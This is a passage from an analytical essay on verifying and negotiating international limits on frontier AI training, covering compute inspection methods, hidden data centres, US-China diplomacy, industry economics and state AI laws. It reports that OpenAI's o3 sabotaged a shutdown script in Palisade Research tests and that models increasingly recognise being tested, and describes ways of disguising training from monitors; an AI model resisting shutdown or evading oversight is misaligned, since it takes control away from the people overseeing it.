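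The agreement is plausible because a frontier training run is, in Daley's words, "a reasonably visible industrial event", and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. Officials also have a place to start counting chips, because the chip supply chain is short.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm:

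- that declared models and their outputs came from the computation the developer reported;
- that those models meet the agreed rules, for example by passing a safety test;
- that known data centres have done no other large-scale work;
- that nobody has hidden data centres, or a large scattered collection of chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies, and interviews with staff. A state would have to evade all six to cheat undetected.

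Network taps could work without revealing everything that passes through them. Each tap computes a fingerprint of the data, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the contents. Later the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator repeats the corresponding work in a secure room. If the results match, the records were accurate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a data centre's traffic without requiring the two sides to trust the same chip, because each would suspect the other of tampering with any chip it supplied.

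The inspector would not need to repeat much of the work. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks will all come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. So 300 clean checks give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the records are false, however large the data centre is. The calculation assumes that the device recorded everything and that the operator could not predict which records the inspector would choose. Training is also harder to repeat than a single answer to a user, because it involves thousands of chips exchanging results for weeks.

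Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU* also include on-site inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could test a company's models for improvements that its declared work does not explain. This would help where inspectors can see little of the development itself. But researchers are still poor at predicting what a given amount of compute and data will produce, and models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

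### Hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. According to Epoch AI figures they cite, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a state might manage to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

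Whether a site of that size matters depends on the limit in the treaty. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run typically gets about 40 per cent of that. A hidden site with 10,000 of them could therefore perform:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

Four of the eight proposals set a firm limit on training compute. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The hidden site would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations and nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. With 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to hide, it could reach 10²⁷ in under ten months.

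A generous limit is therefore much easier to verify than a strict one. But the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, so the limit will eventually have to drop to a level at which hidden sites are easy to run. Like the chip controls, this kind of verification will work only for a limited time, and nobody knows how long.

### What engineers have tested

Nuclear weapons treaties rely on physical measurements that experts from either side can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no accepted measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Engineers have made more progress on the narrower problem of finding out what a chip is doing.

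In the best experiment so far, Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power that one Nvidia H200 chip drew (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). From this alone, their program identified whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI, with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. Training was easy to recognise partly because the chip regularly pauses to update the model's weights, which leaves a pattern in its power use.

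Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training. They prepared their detector for evasion but did not show it the disguise being tested. It still caught training at least 99 per cent of the time for three of the four disguises. This is progress, because only months earlier *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had reported that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. But a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips, and a government would have far more time and money to invent disguises. Even a 3 per cent error rate would mean about 300 errors if inspectors checked 10,000 chips once each.

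Another test dealt with secrecy. OpenMined, a non-profit, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on a demonstration in which each party could inspect a program before it ran on their private data, and saw the results but not one another's data. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that regulators could already use this approach on a large scale for commercial models. The approach relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it.

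Harack doubts that confidential computing could protect state secrets, because its designers did not expect the United States or China to attack it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative, a neutral data centre that both countries would guard. A developer would record fingerprints of its work as it went along, then bring the original data to the site. An agreed program there would check the data and release only the verdict. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

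Two companies are running pilots. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a system that taps the network of a rack of H200s and repeats some of the work. Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes its successes and failures. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support such tools. Amodo would benefit from that support, but it still describes its project as a pilot.

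These tests fall far short of what a treaty would need. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that states could probably get round the technical measures until engineers had made substantial progress, and that many of the devices did not yet exist. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but they depend on people being willing to expose their own government, even where they may go to prison for it.

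Military data centres would be the hardest to include in a system of checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a military site fitted with special hardware could stay cut off from outside networks and release only short, verifiable statements that it was complying. This might satisfy armed forces worried about secrecy, but it would not reassure a rival that there were no other sites without the hardware.

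Diplomacy has so far avoided these difficulties. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents to Chinese officials (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), however, draws on the two countries' past cooperation to explore how they could check shared safety commitments.

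### Better monitoring is also better spying

Daley supports work on verification but doubts that better technology will be enough. Information that shows whether a country is complying can also reveal things it wants to hide. Regular reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine this information with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate how quickly the country could mobilise its compute in a crisis. The rival could also store the data and study it again in five years with a much better AI system.

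Fear of spying can start a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves its rival less sure that the limits are being kept. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks expose more information, so the first government becomes more afraid. AI makes this worse because every improvement in analysis helps inspectors detect cheating but also helps spies learn from the same data, so better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

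Daley draws the political half of the loop from the history of nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, not the result of a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. American opponents of a full ban also argued that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. This was possible, but it was much less certain that anyone could do it without being noticed. An opponent of an AI treaty could likewise present every conceivable way of hiding a training run as proof that the treaty was worthless.

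To slow the loop, Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. An inspection system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Fingerprints and confidential computing are attempts at this. If they worked well enough, they would also weaken Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because inspecting a widely used technology would no longer reveal so much. According to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach can withstand a hostile state. Even a perfect filter would not stop that state from combining the results with what its spies already knew.

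The loop is plausible but not inevitable. Washington and Moscow faced the same fear of spying and still agreed to inspect each other's missiles, though they had decades to do it. Scientists from many countries spent about twenty years developing methods that later became part of the system for monitoring a complete nuclear test ban. A similar effort for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles, because the technology would keep changing. Developers can already improve some models' performance by giving them more computing time for each answer, without any new training run for an inspector to find.

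Speed also matters because, if inspectors discover a banned training run only after it has finished, the developer may already have copied the weights to other sites. The inspectors could then prove the violation but not undo it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, quick challenge inspections and penalties agreed in advance.

### A cartel for military AI

In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe respond to the dead zone by trying to change AI's position in it. They ask how AI affects the weapons that use it, and no longer look for a way to limit AI as a whole. Some enabling technologies, such as the internal combustion engine, made military equipment easier to recognise, while others, such as digital computing, made it harder. Without intervention, AI will probably make it harder too. A warship that needs no crew can look like a cargo ship, and software can turn a delivery drone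 into a weapon within hours.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of the leading AI states and companies that would require military AI to be visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run those systems on special chips or separate networks, and make the systems' decisions easier for people to follow. Members would also insist on these standards when they supplied military AI to allies. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose exporters began to insist on safeguards after India's nuclear test. Vaynman and Volpe prefer a cartel to American leadership alone because they think too many others can already build advanced AI.

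Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments are important customers and could refuse to buy from firms outside the cartel. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it might have lost $600 million a year if it were excluded from regulated markets. Certified products can also sell for higher prices, as sustainably produced wood does.

The proposal has a serious gap. A watermark identifies a system as military, but a government planning a surprise would leave it out, so the absence of a watermark does not show that a system is civilian. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regular audits of military AI systems, yet their own theory predicts that armed forces would refuse them. Open-weight models add to the problem, because a country outside the cartel could put one in a weapon without any member's permission.

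Physical separation is more promising than watermarks. Although the superpowers built missile silos to protect their missiles, the silos also made arms control easier because satellites could see them. Armed forces likewise have their own reasons to keep secret AI systems on separate networks and in guarded buildings. If they do, a rival could learn something about the size of a military AI programme without going inside. It still could not tell what the models were able to do, or whether a commercial data centre was secretly being used for military work.

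Vaynman and Volpe accept that a cartel would work only under certain conditions. Its rules must not weaken members elsewhere by exposing company secrets. Hiding a system's military purpose must not bring a large or lasting advantage. The first state to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work, must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. They assume that the leading powers will reach major advances at about the same time, and concede that if this is wrong, the temptation to cheat could be too great for any agreement.

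## Do commercial and military stakes make restraint too costly?

Even a perfect inspection system would be useless if the countries that lead in AI did not want a limit. The pessimists argue that these countries might not want one, because slowing down costs money and may give a rival a military advantage. Both drawbacks are serious, but whether they outweigh the benefits of restraint depends a good deal on how dangerous AI is to the people who build it. So far, governments have agreed mainly to measures that require them to give up very little.

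### The price of slowing down

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, based on the company plans reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of this spending is for AI, but data centres are the main reason for the increase.

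Much of the money goes to Nvidia. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. The companies that sell AI models are in a weaker position. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports about 1.2 billion weekly users in September, and Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion by late November. But The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

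AI companies have paid for data centres before earning the money back. A data centre costs nearly as much to own when it is half empty as when it is full, so any revenue lost to a rule that delayed new models would reduce the return on that investment by almost the same amount. Shareholders would suffer too. When DeepSeek's cheap R1 model alarmed investors in January 2025, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in a day, the largest such loss in American history. That fall was caused by a competitor, but a strict legal limit on training could well cause another, which a government would have to justify to people with pensions.

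A large industry can also afford to fight restrictions. Suppose a law would stop OpenAI's sales for a month, costing it about $4.2 billion in revenue at the November rate. A campaign that cut the law's chance of passing by five percentage points would save an expected $210 million or so (0.05 × $4.2 billion). This overstates the benefit, since revenue is not profit and few laws would stop all sales. Even so, it explains why the campaign group Leading the Future could start in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A safety law would protect far more people than the industry's backers, but each of them has little reason to pay for a campaign.

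### What the money has bought

The industry has won some important disputes over regulation. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Nvidia got permission to sell its H20 chips, and then its H200 chips, to China. Commercial pressure also helped end the encryption controls of the 1990s.

The AI industry has also lost some political fights. Much of the industry supported a provision in a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 congressional elections, while groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well. It argues that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though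 any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

The elections are better evidence that money cannot guarantee a result than that voters want to slow AI down. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and Transformer found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates who campaigned on AI talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Congress could act on all three without limiting the training of frontier models.

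Governments can regulate even large industries. Drug companies are rich and lobby hard, yet they cannot sell a new medicine without approval. But whenever a government proposes to slow AI companies down, they can argue that the delay will help a foreign army, a concern that drug regulators rarely face.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government describes AI mainly as a race. It titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Trump has said that the main thing that matters is beating China, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump was reluctant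 to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead in the AI race because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

China's government talks more about cooperation. Premier Li Qiang presented its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, also from July 2025, along with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. But China is also trying to do without American technology, and Bessent said its companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s.

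Rules that slow everyone down help a country that is behind and hurt one that is ahead, so either government's language is weak evidence of what it would do if the positions were reversed.

### Why armies want it

*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) gives four reasons armed forces will rely on AI. No human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. AI already navigates, finds targets and evades defences better than people or older software. An attack by 10,000 drones leaves people too little time to respond. Chips are now cheap enough to put a capable model in every drone, which can then keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link.

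Most of Ferguson's evidence comes from Ukraine, which makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. Drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. Ukraine claims more than 800,000 successful strikes in 2025. It uses AI to search satellite images, drone video and hacked security cameras, which lets it pick targets in almost real time. The American military, by contrast, announced a plan in December 2025 to raise its drone production to 300,000 by 2027. Chinese manufacturers expect to make 8 million to 15 million drones this year, but China has not fought a war since 1979 and so has little combat data for training military models.

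These figures are stronger evidence for drones than for AI. Some come from an army at war, which has reasons to exaggerate, and human pilots still steer many of the drones. But the figures do show why a general would be reluctant to give up software that might replace those pilots.

A limit on frontier training would leave much of this untouched, because the model inside a drone has to be small. The armed forces might therefore object less to such a limit than to a ban on AI weapons. But Ferguson expects large military models in huge data centres to direct future drone forces, which would give generals a stake in frontier training. The Pentagon already buys general-purpose models, and in July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

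Spies also use these models. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about 30 companies and government agencies. The tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work itself, and about four of the attempts succeeded.

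### The case against a treaty

An article by Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg makes the fullest recent case that a treaty limiting AI would harm the United States. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

They think China wants such a treaty because it is behind in both models and chips, and a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. They think it also plans to gain an advantage by cheating, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply. In their view, the United States could not catch the cheating because the same model can do both lawful and harmful work.

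Dodge and Hochberg also appeal to history. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet Union broke several arms agreements. The "Atoms for Peace" programme, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civil nuclear technology, sometimes helped countries that later worked on bombs. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to reject a treaty, develop advanced AI as fast as it can, and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea everything they need for it, including chips, cloud access, software and trained people. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs could last another five to ten years.

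Unequal enforcement is a serious concern. An American laboratory that secretly broke a treaty would risk prosecution, whistleblowers and a hostile press, while a Chinese laboratory acting on government orders would have much less to fear at home. Any agreement would therefore need checks that did not depend on Chinese courts.

The historical cases are less persuasive. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that the other powers knew Germany was breaking the Versailles treaty and lacked the will to respond, so neither better inspection nor the absence of a treaty would have helped. Their policy also requires much of the monitoring they say cannot work. They want the government to control even "the chips already in the wild", but a government that could find those chips well enough to deny them to China could also learn a lot about who was running large training jobs. They admit that enforcement is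 poor today. One review of Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

A bigger problem is that Dodge and Hochberg's case for speed leaves out the danger to the United States itself. They think controlling the spread of advanced AI is "incredibly important" partly because models have started to resist being turned off. In 79 of 100 runs of a test by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in seven of 100 runs even when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg note that the tests were artificial. But if they are right to worry, building more powerful models as quickly as possible is dangerous for the United States too.

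### A race that can hurt the racers

A simple game helps show why that loss is so important. Two countries each choose whether to hold back or race, and a higher number means a better result for the country making the choice. The first column of payoffs leaves out any danger from AI itself. The second includes an expected loss to each country of 1.5 if one races and 2 if both do. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact size.

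| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff without danger | Expected loss | Payoff with danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Hold back | Race | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the danger, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races too. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back offers little assurance, because each country would gain by breaking it.

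With the danger included, the best reply to restraint is restraint, because 3 is more than 2.5. The best reply to racing is still racing, because 0 is more than −0.5. This is an assurance game, in which each country is willing to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoffs are:

- Hold back: 3q − 0.5(1 − q) = 3.5q − 0.5
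- Race: 2.5q + 0(1 − q) = 2.5q

Holding back is the better choice when q is more than one-half. The less dangerous the race, the more confident a country must be that its rival will hold back too. With losses of 1.2 from one racer and 1.7 from two, q would have to be above 71 per cent. If one racer causes a loss of less than 1, a country that races alone gains overall despite the danger, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

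Monitoring reduces the trust required. Suppose it exposes a cheating rival early enough for the honest country to start racing too, raising the honest country's payoff from −0.5 to −0.25. The honest country should then hold back if q is above one-third. Imperfect inspections can still be useful in this game because they only have to reduce the honest country's loss when its rival cheats.

A government that expects its rival to build a dangerous AI system anyway may decide to build one too, because in this example the first racer creates most of the danger and a second adds only 0.5. If the second racer added more than 1, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

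Strong encryption could help a criminal or a foreign army, but it could not escape the control of the company that wrote it. Much of the dispute over restraint is therefore about how large a loss to expect. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary commercial and military technology will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks its developers could lose control of it will see an assurance game. Restraint also requires both governments to believe in the danger. If only one does, the other will race, and the worried government's best reply is to race as well.

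Dodge and Hochberg could accept all of this and still oppose a treaty, because they think there is almost no chance that China would hold back. If that chance, q, is 0.1, holding back is worth −0.15 and racing is worth 0.25. But the gap in payoff between both sides racing and both holding back is 3 when AI is dangerous and only 1 when it is not. So the more seriously they take the shutdown tests, the more they should value a way to check whether China is holding back.

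Companies have less reason than countries to hold back. If an AI system caused a disaster, people worldwide would bear most of the loss, while the company's owners would have kept most of the profit from being first. A race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for companies even when it looks like an assurance game to a government.

### Battleships

Rivals have sometimes limited weapons they valued highly, even when those weapons posed no danger to their owners. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, the most prestigious weapons of the time. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The powers scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended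 the limits for the three largest navies to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

Money was a large part of why the governments agreed to limit battleships. Japan was spending roughly a third of its national budget on its navy, Britain was deep in debt after the First World War, and American voters wanted lower taxes. The arms race was so expensive that the governments gained a lot by stopping together. Battleships were also hard to hide, so the treaties could work without inspectors.

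The Washington treaty also counters part of Dodge and Hochberg's case, because it shows that a limit can leave one side ahead. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage, and an AI agreement could in principle let the United States keep some of its lead in computing power. China might refuse such terms, and many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the beginning.

The 1922 naval limits did not last. The navies went on to compete in cruisers, and some of Japan's were heavier than the treaty allowed. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits on its fleet ended two years later. Still, the treaty restrained three rival navies for more than a decade, which would be a very long time in AI.

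Governments today have much less financial reason to limit AI than they had to limit battleships. They paid for battleships themselves, so they saved money by building fewer. Private investors pay for most American AI, and the government can expect tax revenue and military benefits from their spending. If investors tired of losses like OpenAI's, the race might slow without a treaty, but only while money was short.

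### A hotline and a promise

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

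The American and Chinese governments used different names for the subject. The White House said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

Bessent said the two countries also expected to compare methods of pre-release testing for advanced models before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. His account of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI leaves much open to interpretation. In one sentence quoted by AsiaOne, he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second promise is much weaker because it covers only major actions. If Ferguson is right that people are too slow to stop a mass drone attack, both armies will want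 defensive systems that fire without human approval, and will want to classify their use as minor.

None of these measures requires either country to train fewer models, buy fewer chips or admit inspectors. A hotline is worth having in either version of the game, because neither country gains from mistaking an accident for an attack. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and so far that seems accurate. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

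It may still be a start. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the limited test ban less than two months later, although the Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both governments.

### Who signed in Paris

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the companies that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All parties agreed to work towards common methods for testing models and faster warnings about serious incidents.

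Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration on the first day, along with ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) says others can still join. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the companies. The Dutch text also includes "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, a word missing from the same passage in the Canadian text.

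According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, though Bessent joined the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no common limit on risk, and developers have to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The two countries with the most to lose from a limit therefore stayed out of an agreement that does not impose one. This is a bad sign for a treaty that would require them to give something up. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the same promises despite competing directly, which is more encouraging. The promise about shutdowns also has practical value, because a company that wants to hold back needs a working way to stop a training run.

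### Six weeks

Anthropic went further on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown in a September essay, announced the delay on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the company needed time to better protect the model's weights and make the model behave more reliably. No accident or security breach had prompted the decision.

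In both versions of the game, holding back while others race gives the worst result. One explanation for why a company would still choose a six-week delay is that the delay was shorter than its lead. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, six weeks uses up almost half of a lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. A country or company that is ahead can hold back a little without falling behind, and it can speed up again if nobody follows.

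The delay also has a competitive benefit. Better security makes the next model harder for a rival to steal, so some of the six weeks would have made sense even for a company that cared only about winning. Customers and future regulators may also trust Anthropic more. These benefits make the delay weaker evidence of self-sacrifice, but they also make companies more likely to accept similar delays.

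One company's delay does little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The company's smaller experiments continue, and its competitors have not stopped.

A joint delay would achieve more and set each company back less, because none would lose ground to the other participants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier. If OpenAI and Anthropic both waited six weeks, neither would gain on the other, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers could use the time to catch up.

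## Which kinds of rule does the argument leave standing?

The six premises count most against governments' hope of permanently keeping a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands. They matter much less for rules on companies that sell AI under their own names, and most AI laws so far are rules of this kind.

### Six aims

The table gives a rough rating of how much each premise counts against each aim.

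| Aim | Diffuse | Copyable | Getting cheaper | Commercially central | Militarily prized | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the first dangerous model | Some | Little | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Delay its spread | Some | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Stop its spread for good | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Regulate companies that sell AI | Some | Little | Some | Some | Little | Little |
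| Punish harmful use | Little | Some | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| Prepare society for misuse | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little |

Before anyone has built a dangerous model, there is nothing to copy, and only a few companies have enough chips to build one. But all of those companies would have to hold back, including those in rival countries, and each government would want evidence that the others were complying. The main obstacles to this restraint are therefore money, military advantage and verification. Frightened governments might overcome the first two and work hard on the third, but their fear would not make a model harder to copy once it had been built.

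After one developer has the model, a government can still slow its spread by requiring the developer to guard the weights and by limiting who gets chips. Copying and falling costs determine how long the delay lasts.

Stopping the spread for good is much harder, because the policy has to succeed with every developer, every year. Suppose ten developers have a dangerous model, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of publishing the weights or losing them to a thief who does. If the risks are independent, the chance that the weights stay private is:

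- for one year: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent
- for five years: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 per cent

Halving each developer's risk would raise the five-year figure only to 28 per cent, and falling costs would keep adding developers. The odds would be better if one government decided for many developers, as Beijing could for the Chinese ones.

A company that sells AI is easier to control because it wants customers to find it. It has offices, staff and bank accounts, and the bigger the market, the more it loses if a government shuts it out. But it can also use revenue from that market to pay lobbyists.

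Punishing harmful use depends even less on controlling the technology. Fraud is a crime whether a person or a model wrote the email, and a prosecutor does not have to show where the model came from. Open-weight models make culprits harder to trace, because no provider has a record of their prompts. Preparing for misuse does not require keeping AI from anyone, so if the argument's premises are true, they are reasons to start preparing early.

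### Four laws

Three American states have passed laws for developers of frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law a year after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follow SB 53. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers many more companies. The Illinois entries in the table are based on the version of the bill that the state Senate passed.

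| Law | Whom it reaches | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
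| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same two thresholds | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, enforceable on these models since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws require a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if the developer's model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident might involve a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The developer writes the plan itself and is legally required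 to follow it. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state its assessments of the risks from using models internally.

Illinois also requires an independent audit every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Under the Senate's version, the auditor can see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot receive payment that depends on the result. Commercial pressure weakened California's bill before it passed. The bill once required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

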